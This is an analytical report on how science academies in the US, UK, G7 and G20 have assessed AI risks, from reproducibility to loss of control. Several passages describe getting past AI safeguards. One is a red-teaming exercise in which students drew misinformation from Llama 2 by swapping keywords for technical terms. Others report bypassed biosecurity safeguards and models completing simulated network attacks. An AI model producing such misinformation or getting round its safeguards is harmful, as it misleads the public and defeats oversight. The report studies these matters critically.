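Governments and companies could slow the spread of these abilities by restricting who can use the best models, limiting exports of AI hardware, or limiting how widely developers distribute their models. The National Academies thought such measures might give defenders more time but were unlikely to last, because capable models spread around the world, some of them as open-weight models that anyone can download and run.

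While the three authors were writing, Anthropic limited the release of its Claude Mythos model because the model's abilities could be dangerous. Nadya Bliss, one of the three, said in ASU News' *AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution* that limiting release is not enough and that building resilient systems matters much more.

Later events support her view. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the UK institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. By December, two models from a different company had completed a much harder one. One developer's restraint can't stop another from reaching the same level, but a delay of some months still helps if defenders use it to fix their systems.

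Because the UK institute had switched off the OpenAI models' safeguards, its results don't show what members of the public can do with those models. Protection against misuse depends on how well the safeguards work, and some evidence from biology suggests that determined users can get around them. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that people had bypassed its biosecurity safeguards, including ones that block users in certain regions. Those people were working scientists, and the company did not claim that they meant harm.

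### The long-term case for defenders

The authors were more hopeful about the long term. Many organisations now check their security periodically. With AI, they could continuously look for flaws, repair them, watch for intruders and respond to attacks, with these processes all sharing an up-to-date picture of the network. AI could also help with formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software meets its specification.

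The paper's best argument is that defenders know more about their own systems. A company can give its AI full access to its code, settings and activity logs, while an outsider has to discover these things piece by piece. As AI gets better at using such information, the side with more of it should gain more, and attackers would find this advantage hard to copy.

The case is plausible, but the authors wrote only that AI "may" make this possible, given sustained investment and better incentives, and they gave no date. Paul England, another of the three, called the longer-term outlook "cautiously optimistic" in Galvin's news release. The authors compared the present with the late 1990s, when companies connected their systems to the internet much faster than they secured them. Major breaches did damage before they eventually led to regulation, reporting rules and insurance.

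An organisation also has to use existing defences, because better AI does little for one that hasn't taken basic security steps. In the February attack that GAO described, the compromised devices had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication, a long-established protection that requires a second proof of identity.

Two of GAO's 16 policy options would slow defenders down, and the consultation had identified slowness as their weakness. One would require human authorisation before an AI security tool takes any consequential action, and the other would restrict autonomous AI in important functions until someone has certified it. Both are reasonable precautions, since a defensive AI that makes a mistake could shut down the network it is protecting. A workable compromise might let the AI disconnect a single laptop by itself but require a person's approval to take a whole hospital offline.

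### AI as a tool in human hands

Both National Academies documents assume that a person is behind the attack. The biology committee relied on a 2018 framework that considers how usable a technology is, how well it would work as a weapon, what resources and skills an attacker would need, and how well society could limit the damage. Under this framework, AI agents are a tool that could reduce the know-how a malicious person needs.

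The cybersecurity paper described AI as a tool for attack, a tool for defence, and a target. It discussed agents that probe networks and change tactics by themselves, and warned of autonomous attacks too large for people to handle. Autonomy here means that the software carries out the steps after someone has chosen the goal. The paper came closest to discussing loss of control when it noted that an agent's errors can spread through automated workflows. In her ASU News interview, Bliss described AI as "just a type of technology" that people can use for good or bad.

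By contrast, OpenAI's May 2026 framework and Anthropic's June 2026 policy proposal both cover loss of control as well as cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The difference affects which safeguards look useful. Restricting access keeps a capable model away from dangerous customers, but it does nothing about a model that misbehaves inside the company that built it. Human authorisation could help in both cases, provided the model can't get around it. The Zero Energy test is also relevant to both. The institute told the models to break in, so the results are not evidence that they would try it without being told to, but a model that did try would have the same skills.

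## Royal Society reports on machine learning and AI in science

The US committees mostly answered questions that their sponsors had agreed to, but the Royal Society chose its own subject when it launched a project on machine learning in November 2015. The project was broad, covering what the technology could do over the next five to ten years and the obstacles it faced. The Society's later work concentrated on how scientists use AI, where the main dangers were results that nobody could check and tools that people could misuse.

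### How the Society makes a report

A working group of experts guides each of the Royal Society's large reports on AI. The statistician Peter Donnelly, a Fellow of the Society, chaired the 14-person group for *Machine Learning* (2017). Only five of the group were Fellows. The Society's policy staff worked with the group, which drew on workshops, public events and evidence that outsiders submitted. Four outside experts reviewed the report's technical content and presentation, though the Society didn't ask them to endorse its conclusions. The Society's governing Council then approved the report.

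These steps resemble the American ones, but the Society treated conflicts of interest differently. Members declared possible conflicts and served as individuals. By the time the report came out, four of the 14 worked for Google DeepMind, Amazon or Uber, and one of them was DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. The US rules might well have kept some of them off a consensus committee. Including them gave the Society first-hand knowledge of the technology, but their jobs are worth remembering when reading its advice on regulation.

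### What the public worried about in 2017

The Society and the polling company Ipsos MORI surveyed a representative sample of 978 people in the UK. Only 9 percent had heard the term "machine learning", but 89 percent knew of at least one of eight of its uses, such as computers that answer spoken questions. The Society then held meetings in Birmingham, Huddersfield, London and Oxford, where members of the public and the working group discussed examples from healthcare, policing, transport and other fields.

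Participants had four main worries. Machines might hurt people, for instance through a car crash or a wrong diagnosis. They might replace workers, or leave people unable to do things for themselves. They might make services such as social care less human, and they might narrow people's choices by putting them in the wrong category. Participants often brought up jobs without prompting.

Participants judged each use of machine learning separately, by who would benefit and what would happen if the system made a mistake. Most wanted a person involved in decisions with serious consequences, but nobody suggested this was necessary for film recommendations. In the survey, 32 percent said the organisation using machine learning should be accountable if it went wrong, and 3 percent said the machine should be.

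These answers predate ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to opinion today. They mattered at the time because the working group saw public distrust as a risk in itself. It warned of a "potentially substantial backlash" if the benefits were not widely shared, and chose many of its research priorities to address what the public had said.

### Advice on data, skills and regulation

The working group wanted the government to make more public data available for machine learning and to help create open standards for it. It wanted schools to teach the basic ideas within five years, and asked the government to consider funding new master's courses and to give machine learning priority when it allocated extra PhD places. It also wanted postgraduates in the field to study ethics, and research funders to support work on seven problems: interpretability (whether people can understand how a system reached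 its answer), robustness, privacy, fairness, cause and effect, human-machine interaction, and security.

A hospital model shows why interpretability was on the list. The model predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to suffer complications or die, and it rated those who also had asthma as lower risk than doctors would have expected. These patients had survived more often in the data, but only because doctors had treated them more intensively. A hospital that relied on the model might have given them less treatment. Researchers caught the mistake because they could examine how the model used its inputs.

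The group opposed a single system of governance for machine learning. It thought that each sector should handle its own problems, and that new rules on data were more urgent. This fitted what the Society had heard from the public, who judged each use separately. Technology companies also had reason to like this advice, though there is no sign that the group members who worked for them pushed for it. The advice suits a model built for one purpose, such as reading X-rays, but is less suitable for a general-purpose model that hospitals, banks and schools all use, because no sector's regulator is responsible for the model itself.

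In October 2017 the Royal Society welcomed a government review of AI, saying it was consistent with several of the Society's recommendations. This agreement is not very surprising, since the Society had contributed to the review, but it suggests that ministers were paying attention to the Society's advice.

### Why explanations are difficult

The Society's November 2019 policy briefing, *Explainable AI*, set out why people might want explanations and how researchers try to provide them. The 2017 working group had already described the main difficulty. A system that follows a few simple rules is easy to understand but may be less accurate. Researchers can instead build the most accurate system they can and train a second one to explain it, but the second only approximates the first, so its explanation may be wrong in an important case and give the user false confidence. The US study of human-AI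 teams later raised a similar concern, that explanations can increase trust without adding useful information.

Bias was the other common worry at this time. A Royal Society note on a May 2019 workshop with the US National Academy of Sciences warned that AI could reinforce social divisions, especially for people who are already marginalized.

The Society has since archived its web pages for the 2017 project and the 2019 briefing, with a notice that the content may not represent its current position, so quotations from either document should include its date.

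### The disinformation exercise before Bletchley

On 25 October 2023, a week before the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the Society hosted an official pre-summit meeting called Science x AI Safety. Ministers, scientists and technology experts discussed near-term risks and how likely they were. Adrian Smith, then the Society's president, wrote afterwards that the discussion had contributed to the summit.

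The afternoon was more practical. The Society and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, ran a red-teaming exercise, in which people play the part of attackers to find a system's weaknesses. According to the Royal Society's *Red teaming large language models (LLMs) for resilience to scientific disinformation*, 40 postgraduate students in health and climate science tried to get false or misleading science out of Llama 2, a language model from Meta. Each student played two of four roles:

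- a "Good Samaritan", who means well but spreads mistakes
- a profiteer, who wants to sell something
- an attention hacker, who enjoys causing trouble
- a coordinated influence operator, who runs a campaign to advance an agenda

In two hours the students submitted more than 260 responses, most of which contained apparent misinformation. One student asked for an advertisement for an imaginary oil-based fuel that did no environmental damage, and Llama 2 wrote one with invented statistics attributed to a made-up study. Another asked about long Covid, and the model replied that the condition did not exist.

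The safeguards usually blocked well-known falsehoods about Covid-19 and climate change. They were much weaker on less familiar subjects, and some students got around them by using technical terms, such as "radiative forcing" instead of "climate change". This suggests the safeguards depended heavily on keywords. It is also a good reason to involve scientists in such tests, since a non-specialist might never think of such terms.

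The exercise did not measure how often Llama 2 fails. The instructions for several tasks told students to submit a conversation once the model had produced something misleading, so a high share of misleading submissions was close to guaranteed. To measure the failure rate, the organisers would also have needed to count the attempts that produced nothing misleading. They didn't compare the model with a search engine or a student writing unaided, so the results don't show how much it would help someone who wanted to spread false claims. The account of the Good Samaritans is inconsistent. According to one passage, the safeguards were effective against them, but according to another, all four roles succeeded in producing misinformation.

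The students left more confident about using language models in their research and less concerned about misinformation in their own fields, even though the exercise was meant to draw attention to a danger. Perhaps this was because they had seen how clumsy some of the output was. One student remarked that a well-crafted human falsehood was still harder to spot.

Staff of the two organisations wrote the note, which does not necessarily represent the Society's position. TIME reported that Meta sent an observer and said it would use the findings to strengthen its safeguards.

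A later test gives a better idea of the failure rate. Researchers instructed five models, including a newer version of Llama, to answer ten health questions falsely, in a scientific tone and with fabricated references. GDN Online reported that four complied every time, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused more than half the time. All five are now old, but the difference between them shows that developers could already have made their models refuse more often.

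### Why opaque models threaten reproducibility

*Science in the age of AI* (2024) is the Royal Society's most detailed work on AI. It examines how AI is changing research and how governments, funders and universities should respond. Alison Noble, a biomedical engineer and Fellow, chaired its working group of nine. More than 100 scientists contributed through interviews, workshops and other activities, and the Society commissioned a review of patents and a classification of AI techniques in science. Clifford Lynch, director of the Coalition for Networked Information, saw considerable overlap with American reports but thought the British one was broader and focused more on generative AI.

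The working group's central argument starts from the premise that a result becomes credible when other researchers can examine how it was obtained and reproduce it. AI can make this harder in several ways. The original team may not publish its code or data, or may describe its methods too briefly. Other researchers may lack the computing power to repeat the work, and if a company owns the model, they may not be able to inspect it. Even with full access, it may be impossible to explain how the model reached its answer.

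These obstacles can let unsound results survive. The Royal Society's *Opaque AI research tools could undermine trust and accuracy of scientific findings* (2024) reported that other researchers could not reproduce a growing number of AI-based studies. Bad results can harm people who rely on them and weaken public trust in science. Incentives add to the problem because researchers may feel pressured to use an advanced AI method where a simpler one would do, which the Royal Society described as the risk of being "good at AI" rather than "good at science".

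The argument combines two problems that need different remedies. A company can end its secrecy about a model by publishing it, but a large neural network remains hard to explain after publication. A model that nobody can explain can still give reproducible results if other teams can run it on new cases and check the answers. Secrecy is therefore the more serious obstacle to reproducibility, and the easier one for funders and journals to address.

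### How data leakage inflates a result

Some studies can't be reproduced because of a mistake called data leakage. Researchers normally train a model on one part of their data and test it on the rest. Leakage happens when information from the test part gets into the training, which makes the test too easy. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* reports leakage in about 650 papers across 30 fields, most of them medical, and suggests that the true number is far higher.

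An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A team training a model to detect a lung disease has 1,000 X-rays, four from each of 250 patients. It shuffles the X-rays, trains the model on 800 of them and tests it on the other 200. The patient in a test image is absent from the training data only if their other three X-rays also ended up in the test set, and the chance of this is about 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. For the other 99.2 percent of test images, the training data includes at least one X-ray of the same patient, labeled with the correct diagnosis.

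Suppose the model has learned to recognise individual patients from the shape of their ribs. It is right 98 percent of the time about people it has seen before, but only 70 percent of the time about strangers. Its test score will be:

0.992 × 98% + 0.008 × 70% ≈ 97.8%.

The team reports an accuracy of nearly 98 percent. Then another hospital buys the model, and the accuracy there is 70 percent because none of its patients were in the training data. The team could have avoided the inflated figure by keeping all four of each patient's X-rays in the same set, either training or test.

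If a second team reran the same code on the same X-rays, it would get about 98 percent again, so repeating the calculation doesn't expose the error. To find it, someone has to check how the first team divided the data or try the model on new patients, and both are much easier if the team has published its code and model. Openness therefore helps even with a mistake that has little to do with how opaque the model is.

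### Four recommendations, and the problem of dual use

The first of the Royal Society's four recommendations was to widen access to computing power and data, perhaps through regional centres similar to CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. The second was to make AI tools easier for scientists to use, and to train them to recognise when they need expert help. The third was for AI-based research to follow open-science principles. For example, funders could require reproducibility checklists in grant applications, and journals could reward researchers who publish failed results. A checklist that included a question about how a team divided its data would catch many cases like that of the X-rays.

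The last recommendation was for scientists to learn to oversee the AI systems they use. The working group listed several dangers, including biased data, deliberate corruption of training data, scientific misinformation and the malicious repurposing of AI models. Such repurposing is a dual-use risk, since a model that helps chemists find medicines, for example, might also help someone find poisons. The group wanted funders to pay for classifications of AI risk in particular fields, especially sensitive ones such as chemical and biological research. It also wanted scientists to learn to test models for dangerous uses before releasing them.

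The third and fourth recommendations conflict to some extent. Publishing a model and its training data lets researchers check the work, but it also gives the model to anyone who wants to misuse it. The working group recognised this and favoured releasing models with guidance and safeguards, while calling for more research on how to limit the risks. This approach may work when a company runs the model on its own computers, but it works less well for a model such as Llama 2, which people can download and use without the developer's oversight. The US committee on AI and biology faced the same conflict a year later, when it asked for both large public datasets and warnings about dangerous ones.

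None of the four recommendations has a cost estimate or a deadline, and many of the suggested actions are for broad groups such as "research funders, research institutions and industry actors". A funder could agree with all of them and reasonably wait for someone else to start. The firmest idea is to make industry release the benchmarks, training data and methods behind its research, since a government could require this, but the group offered it only as an option for policymakers to consider.

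### The US-UK forum of June 2024

Two weeks after publishing the report, the Society hosted a two-day forum in London with the US National Academy of Sciences. Noble presented the British findings, and the mathematician Terence Tao presented a report from the US president's science advisers, which recommended that AI assist human scientists rather than replace them. The organisers did not want the forum to produce conclusions. The National Academy of Sciences' summary, *An inflection point for scientific research*, appeared in November 2025 and records the speakers' own opinions.

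One disagreement was over whether science needs explanations at all. Victoria Stodden of the University of Southern California argued that as researchers become less able to explain their discoveries, they should put more emphasis on whether results are precise, useful and open to checking. She wanted a digital scientific record that computers could process and verify. On this view, an opaque model is acceptable if its answers pass demanding tests. Noble had compared AI systems to a scientific colleague whose insights one would expect to be able to verify. This is close to Stodden's position, because a colleague's hunches can also be hard to explain.

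Protein research provides some support for Stodden. John Moult of the University of Maryland described CASP, a recurring competition he co-founded that compares methods of predicting protein structures. Biologists came to trust DeepMind's AlphaFold largely because it did so well there, even though it is hard to understand how it produces its predictions. A competition also prevents leakage, provided the organisers keep the answers secret until the predictions are in. But only some fields have such good tests. Caroline Uhler of the Broad Institute pointed out that predicting the effects of an untried treatment requires knowledge of causes, and a model that has only learned correlations may fail once someone intervenes, as the pneumonia model would have.

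Another speaker, Mark Kelson of the University of Exeter, suggested random checks of whether researchers had shared the data and code for recent papers. Xiaoxuan Liu, a clinician in Birmingham, said that only a small fraction of studies comparing AI with health professionals in medical imaging met high standards, and that fewer than 5 percent of skin-cancer datasets recorded patients' skin colour. Without that information, a hospital can't tell whether a model works equally well for all its patients.

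Stuart Feldman of Schmidt Sciences, a research funder, noted that AI models have built-in randomness, so repeating an experiment may give a different result. Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California was more hopeful and thought AI could help to reproduce published work, since human scientists also make errors and report their methods badly.

Some of the remarks now look wrong. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, said that generative AI could not produce anything truly novel, but AI has since designed working viruses. Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, was closer to right when he speculated that AI might discover theories beyond human intuition.

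### How the Society's idea of risk changed

In 2017 the Royal Society's working group was mainly concerned about patients, workers and customers being harmed by systems that made errors or treated them unfairly. It discussed misuse only briefly, mostly the risk of hackers taking over household devices. By 2024 the Society was also worried about damage to science itself and about people deliberately using scientific AI to do harm. The 2017 group had relied mostly on research and public discussion as remedies, but in response to these newer concerns the 2024 group wanted scientists to look for dangerous uses before a model's release.

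Its treatment of more general AI changed much less. The 2017 group wrote that human-level AI was "still some time from being delivered". It asked for research to keep systems "under control of the rightful user" and to deal with unintended consequences, but only in a short passage at the end of a section on cybersecurity. IBTimes UK told its readers more simply that humans would always be in control.

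By the time of the Bletchley summit, some of the Society's Fellows were warning of existential risk. Smith acknowledged their warnings but wrote that hype about such risks could distract from problems already known to be real, such as threats to privacy, biased decisions and misinformation. He offered no evidence that attention to one kind of risk reduces attention to the other. The Society's experience suggests the opposite, since the summit, which became famous for its discussion of extreme risks, brought ministers and journalists to a meeting about near-term ones.

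The 2024 working group noted that warnings about risks to humanity had made AI a mainstream political issue, but it left artificial general intelligence outside its scope. At the forum, David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute spoke about the subject mainly to correct exaggerated expectations. Smith and Marcia McNutt, the US academy's president, listed transparency, reproducibility, ethical use and fair access as challenges in their preface to the 2025 summary. The Society also joined that year's S7 statement on advanced technology and data security.

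Gil imagined AI systems that write scientific papers and work as partners in research. She presented this as an opportunity, but it came closer to loss of control than anything in the Society's recommendations. The 2024 recommendations depend on a human scientist who understands the work well enough to notice when the AI is wrong. If AI chose the question, ran the analysis and wrote the paper, fewer scientists would understand the work that well.

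## Joint statements of the G7 science academies

The Royal Society also advises governments together with six other academies, in short statements to the leaders of the G7. The statements on AI are a few pages long and give almost no evidence. In a 2024 statement, the academies wrote that as AI becomes more capable and puts human control at greater risk, it will need formal safety guarantees before anyone deploys it. This is probably the strongest sentence about advanced AI that they have signed together, and it went further than the US committees or the Royal Society's own working groups had.

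### How the academies agree on a text

Italy's national academy, the Accademia Nazionale dei Lincei (2024), reports that the Royal Society started the joint statements in 2005, when Britain hosted the summit. The academies have issued statements every year since except 2014, when the other members suspended Russia's presidency of what was then the G8.

The host country's academy leads work on the joint statements. For 2019, France's Académie des sciences invited the other academies to Paris and proposed three themes, including AI, according to Germany's national academy, the Leopoldina (2019). The German science news service idw reported that the academies spent months in 2025 drafting texts on topics linked to the G7 summit's agenda.

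The Académie des sciences, which hosted the 2026 meeting, had begun work on the S7 academies' *Large Satellite Constellations* (2026) in 2025. According to the Royal Society of Canada (2026), groups of experts from the seven academies prepared that statement and two others, and each academy reviewed and approved them. The heads of the academies then signed them, according to François Baccelli (2026) in *The joint Call of the Science Academies on the G7 Governments*. The academies met in Paris on 18 and 19 May and presented the statements to President Emmanuel Macron on the second day. The statements then went to the other G7 governments through the sherpas, the officials who prepare the summit for their leaders.

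The Royal Society gave the summit dates as 15 to 17 June, so the sherpas had less than four weeks to use the advice. Officials have probably settled much of the leaders' declaration by then. A statement that arrives in May may still affect the wording, but it is unlikely to add a new subject to the agenda unless the academies have been talking to officials for months.

The academies use the meeting mostly to present their statements. In Rome in 2024, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi of the University of Milan introduced the AI statement and two other professors from Italian universities discussed it, according to the programme in the Accademia Nazionale dei Lincei's *S7 + SSH7 Academies Meeting* (2024). The academies had given the statements to Italy's president by the end of the first day, so the discussion can hardly have changed them.

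Every academy must approve the text, so any of them can object to a sentence. An academy that still disagrees may abstain from signing, though the Royal Society's *G-Science Academies meetings* calls this exceptional. A US consensus committee can print a dissent, but a joint statement has no space for one, and readers can't tell which sentences the academies weakened to reach agreement. The academies' accounts of the process don't mention outside reviewers or a public comment period. The signatures commit the institutions more firmly than a workshop record or a rapid consultation would, but the evidence behind each sentence is much harder to check.

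The National Academies' *Joint Science Academies Statements on Global Issues* describes the joint statements as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". That description is not quite accurate for AI, because in 2024 the academies called for new laws.

### Jobs, bias and weapons in 2019

G7 leaders addressed AI before their academies did. At their 2018 summit in Charlevoix, Quebec, they agreed on a common vision for AI, in which they promised to encourage trustworthy systems and take account of possible malicious uses, according to the Government of Canada (2018). The G7 science academies' statement that year, *Déclaration des académies des sciences du G7*, was about digital technology in general and treated AI as one source of new industries.

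Their first statement devoted to AI was the G7 science academies' *Artificial intelligence and society* (2019). It named these risks:

- job losses and wider inequality while economies adjust
- biased decisions, and systems that drift into bias as they learn from new data
- misuse of personal data
- decisions that nobody can explain to the people they affect
- robots that injure people
- autonomous weapons, which might start an arms race, make war more likely, or help oppressors and terrorists

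The statement did not mention AI systems escaping human control, and it covered little misuse apart from weapons and attacks on datasets. The G7 science academies complained that "fantasy narratives" shaped the public's idea of AI and robots. They also wrote that people often overestimate how fast technology will change, a claim that looks less accurate now than it did then.

The academies made eight recommendations, which policymakers should "encourage" and scientists should "commit to". This leaves unclear who has to do what. For example, the academies wanted people to be able to challenge important decisions that AI suggests, such as the choice of a medical treatment, but didn't say whether a law, a hospital or a software company should provide this right.

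The academies recommended that the relevant United Nations body consider international limits on autonomous weapons. They took no position on a ban, but noted that some organisations wanted one and that it would need precise definitions of "weapon" and "autonomy". If there were no ban, they wanted any such weapon to comply with humanitarian law and a specific person to remain accountable for its use.

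The academies also wrote that AI should be safe and secure, and that uses involving vulnerable people "may require provably correct systems". A robot that lifts patients out of bed might be an example. The academies' wording was cautious and addressed particular uses of AI, but a much bolder version appeared five years later.

### What the academies added in 2024

The G7 science academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2024) has 12 numbered points on three pages. The British Academy signed too, because the Italian hosts had also invited academies of the humanities and social sciences. All eight of the 2019 recommendations have a recognisable counterpart in the new list, and the sentence about arms races and terrorists is repeated almost unchanged. Four subjects have their own points for the first time: intellectual property, the cost and energy use of computing, open-source models,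 and alignment (getting AI systems to act in line with human values).

| Subject | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety before use | Proof of correctness may be necessary where people are vulnerable | Formal guarantees required as AI puts human control at greater risk |
| Work | Research and education to prepare for changes in jobs | Incentives for AI that meets unmet needs instead of replacing people |
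| AI-generated content | Not covered | Legally enforced standards |
| Open-source models | Not covered | Democratic oversight, and the same safety rules as for closed models |
| Autonomous weapons | A UN body should consider limits | Quick action by "society", with no institution named |
| Cooperation with companies | A way to deploy useful AI safely and quickly | Society draws red lines, and developers show that they have not crossed them |

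The last row contains one of the best ideas in the text. The G7 science academies wanted developers to show that their systems stay within limits set by regulators and democratic processes, much as engineers write a safety case for an aircraft or a railway. Normally a regulator has to show that a product is dangerous before it can act. But the academies put this idea at the end of a point about public-private cooperation, where an official could easily miss it, and they didn't propose any red lines.

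The academies wrote that governments "must" subject decisions about releasing powerful open-source models to democratic oversight. This is hard to carry out because once thousands of people have downloaded a model, a regulator can't realistically apply safety rules to every copy. Oversight would have to happen before release, and the academies did not say who would decide or how powerful a model would have to be to require it.

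In general, the 2024 measures are stricter than the earlier ones but no easier to enforce. The academies asked for copyright reform, legal standards on AI-generated content and laws requiring documentation. They named no agency, deadline or budget. They mentioned the Hiroshima Process, a set of voluntary principles for advanced AI that G7 leaders published in October 2023, but did not say which parts governments should make compulsory.

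### Powerful systems and human control

The first two points of the 2024 statement bear most directly on frontier AI. The first point opens with powerful systems that could endanger the public if misused, and its remedy is to secure them against cyber and physical attack. This would help against a criminal gang that steals a model, but not against a paying customer who uses it to plan an attack, which was at least as obvious a danger in 2024. The rest of the point covers data protection, including how long a company keeps users' data.

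Under the second point, formal safety guarantees "will be required" before deployment once AI systems become more capable and "present greater risks to human control". In computer science, a formal guarantee usually means a mathematical proof. Engineers can prove, for example, that a lift's software will never open the doors between floors. But such a proof needs a specification, and there is no accepted one for "stays under human control". The US committee on safety-critical systems also found in 2025 that proof methods were far behind the best models. Taken literally, this requirement would forbid deploying the most capable systems, perhaps for many years. Companies have since released many frontier models without such a guarantee.

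The next sentence suggests a weaker meaning. In it, the academies call for strict standards for verification, testing and monitoring after deployment, "ideally" by independent bodies that also look for hidden bias. A company could meet much of this with methods it already has. The two readings are very different, and the academies did not say which one they meant. Perhaps some drafters wanted proofs and others wanted tests, but the academies published no record of the discussion.

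The statement also gives no threshold for "more capable" and does not describe how humans might lose control. An official who wanted to act on the point would still have to decide which models it covers, what counts as a guarantee and who checks it. The statement matters even so, because the eight academies that signed it accepted that risks to human control grow with capability and that this could be a reason to withhold a system from use.

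In its own summary of the AI statement, the host academy, the Accademia Nazionale dei Lincei, highlighted secure, transparent and reliable systems, confidentiality, socially useful applications and cooperation between companies and public institutions. It did not mention what the academies had written about human control.

### AI and data security in 2025

The G7 science academies published *Advanced Technologies and Data Security* on 8 May 2025, during Canada's G7 presidency. The four-page statement covers both AI and data protection. The Leopoldina's catalogue lists the statement's subjects as generative AI, large language models, privacy, innovation policy and big data.

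When the statement appeared, Mark Walport, the Royal Society's foreign secretary, said that research was fundamental to understanding and managing AI's potential risks, but he did not name any. He wanted the G7 to address ethical use, fair access, the future direction of AI and international collaboration, and to make sure everyone benefits. These priorities are much closer to those of 2019 than to the 2024 sentence on human control, though a comment in one academy's press release is only weak evidence of what all seven thought.

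### AI as a tool in 2026

The three 2026 statements are about the Arctic, satellites and brain health, not AI. The S7 academies' *Advancing Brain Health (including Mental Health) for Global Societal Resilience* (2026) presents AI mainly as a research tool for charting how brains grow and age, combining medical and social data, and developing drugs. The academies wanted the G7 to prioritize research funding for projects that use AI to integrate data. A short passage on ethics covers privacy and the use of AI to decode brain activity, and refers readers to existing international frameworks.

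The statement on satellites covers AI both as a tool on board and as a reason for launching more satellites. The academies had expected about 80,000 more within ten years. A project announced later would put AI data centres in orbit and need a million satellites, a scale the academies called "alarming". They were worried about collisions and the night sky, not about what the AI in those data centres might do.

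The proposals for satellites are much more concrete than those for AI. The S7 academies asked for a permanent international body to manage orbits, an intergovernmental panel to publish regular scientific assessments, and eventually a treaty. They proposed nothing similar in their 2019 and 2024 statements on AI. The closest was a suggestion that a UN body consider limits on weapons.

The academies gave strong advice on satellites, another fast-moving industry led by a few companies, so those traits can't explain why their advice on AI is weaker. One difference is that the dangers in orbit are easier to count, whereas AI has no equally simple measure of how close the world is to an accident. Trackers follow more than 28,000 objects in orbit larger than 10 centimetres, and SpaceX's Starlink constellation alone made more than 100,000 manoeuvres in one year to avoid collisions.

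### How often the academies chose AI

*A comparative analysis of themes across S- and G-Statements* (2024), commissioned by the InterAcademy Partnership, compares what academies wrote to the G7 and G20 with what leaders later declared, covering 2013 to 2023. A consultant read 46 academy documents and 76 leaders' documents, identified 42 themes, and recorded whether each theme had a major mention, a minor mention or none in each year.

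The 2019 statement is the only academy document on the review's list with AI in its title. The academies' texts mention AI in six of the 11 years, but this count includes passing examples. The G7 academies have made AI the sole subject of a statement twice since 2005, in 2019 and 2024.

The InterAcademy Partnership sorted the themes into four patterns. Academies and leaders wrote about some themes, such as climate change, at the same time and kept doing so. The academies seemed to come first on a few, such as neglected tropical diseases. Others, including how to assess researchers, never got much attention from leaders. In the fourth pattern, which includes AI, leaders came first. The review suggests that the academies may have been responding to politicians' interest in AI instead of creating it. This fits the timing of the leaders' 2018 vision, which came a year before the academies' first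 AI statement.

It also found that leaders often addressed security, but academies rarely did. This could be because leaders get security advice elsewhere, or because academies deliberately avoid the subject. Either would help explain why the academies wrote so little about the misuse of AI.

For subjects where leaders are ahead of the academies, the review advises academies to follow new themes in leaders' declarations and to write about them even before scientists agree, as long as they openly acknowledge the lack of agreement. This advice would suit loss of control well. A statement could set out what experts dispute and what governments should do in the meantime, which would be more useful than an ambiguous sentence that everybody could sign.

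### Why a match doesn't prove influence

The review's preface says that academies and governments are "well-aligned", and that academies can bring new issues to leaders' attention. The methods section is rightly more cautious, noting that the study tested only for correlation and that a theme's appearance in an academy statement does not imply that leaders took it from the statement. The InterAcademy Partnership also has an interest in showing that academies matter.

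G7 leaders mentioned AI in all six years in which the academies did, but this is weak evidence that the academies influenced them. The leaders may have mentioned AI because voters and companies were talking about it, in which case they would have done so even if no official had read the academies' statements.

The academies also tend to choose topics linked to the summit's agenda, which makes matches likely. The same event can prompt both academies and leaders to address a topic, as Covid-19 did. Two texts can match on a theme as broad as "AI" and still disagree completely, since one might call for a ban and the other for a subsidy. The review also combined the G7 with the G20, so a sentence from one group's academies could match a declaration by the other group's leaders.

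At their 2024 summit, G7 leaders took up two subjects that the academies had mentioned two months earlier, but this is not evidence that the academies influenced them. The leaders announced an action plan on AI's effects on employment and welcomed wider support for the Hiroshima Process, according to the news report *G-7 agrees to launch action plan over AI impact on labour*. They had already promised in 2018 to support training for jobs that involve AI, and they had launched the Hiroshima Process themselves before the academies mentioned it.

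A better test is whether leaders adopt something distinctive that they had not already planned, such as formal guarantees for AI or a burden of proof on developers. The satellite statement allows such a test because it asked for a specific body and a treaty. *How to advance the S7's recommendations on large satellite constellations*, an Aerospace America article by a member of the working group, reported that none of the nine declarations from the Évian summit was about space. The French presidency said that a separate space summit in September would deal with satellite constellations. The writer feared that the September summit would focus more on European industry than on keeping orbits usable.

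Access to leaders also does not guarantee influence. Macron met the scientists who presented the 2026 statements, and his office reported that he reaffirmed his commitment to free and open science, according to the Japanese science agency JST (2026). This was welcome to scientists, but it did not commit him to anything on orbits or brain health.

The absence of a match doesn't prove failure either. Officials may have used a statement in private or in a later negotiation, as the InterAcademy Partnership points out. Advice can also have an effect in other ways. For example, the US National Academies began planning workshops on the satellite recommendations soon after they appeared. The review didn't interview the sherpas or compare drafts of the leaders' declarations from before and after the academies' texts arrived, and both would be needed to find out whether the AI statements had any effect.

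### The G20, the BRICS countries and the InterAcademy Partnership

The academies of the G20 countries have issued their own joint statements since 2017, under the name Science20 or S20. The group includes the academies of China, India and Russia, which makes agreement harder to reach but more valuable, because no single bloc controls AI.

The S20 took up AI later than the G20 governments did. *Step by step, world leaders strive to find consensus on AI development* (2019), an article by the news service Science Business, describes an agreement the governments reached in 2019 as the first international agreement on how AI should work. That year's S20 statement was about oceans and coasts.

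The S20 took up AI in 2024, when Brazil hosted. S20 Brasil's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is mostly about development, with long passages on education, computing power and poorer countries' dependence on foreign technology. But it also says it is essential to work out how to constrain and align systems that may become more capable than people in many ways. It asks G20 countries to discuss new intergovernmental institutions to oversee AI that could operate "beyond human control or oversight", a proposal that governments could begin to negotiate. It describes loss of control more clearly than the G7 academies did.

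It also has the least authority of these texts. A note at the top calls it the chair's summary and warns that S20 members do not necessarily share its positions. Outsiders cannot tell how many academies objected, or to what, so it would be wrong to write that "the G20 academies" want institutions for international oversight. The text also warns against overregulation but does not explain how to reconcile this with a regulator for uncontrollable AI.

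The S20's 2025 statement, under South African leadership, was instead about the wellbeing of people and ecosystems, according to the Australian Academy of Science's *Science20 statement calls for urgent, science-driven action to protect the wellbeing*.

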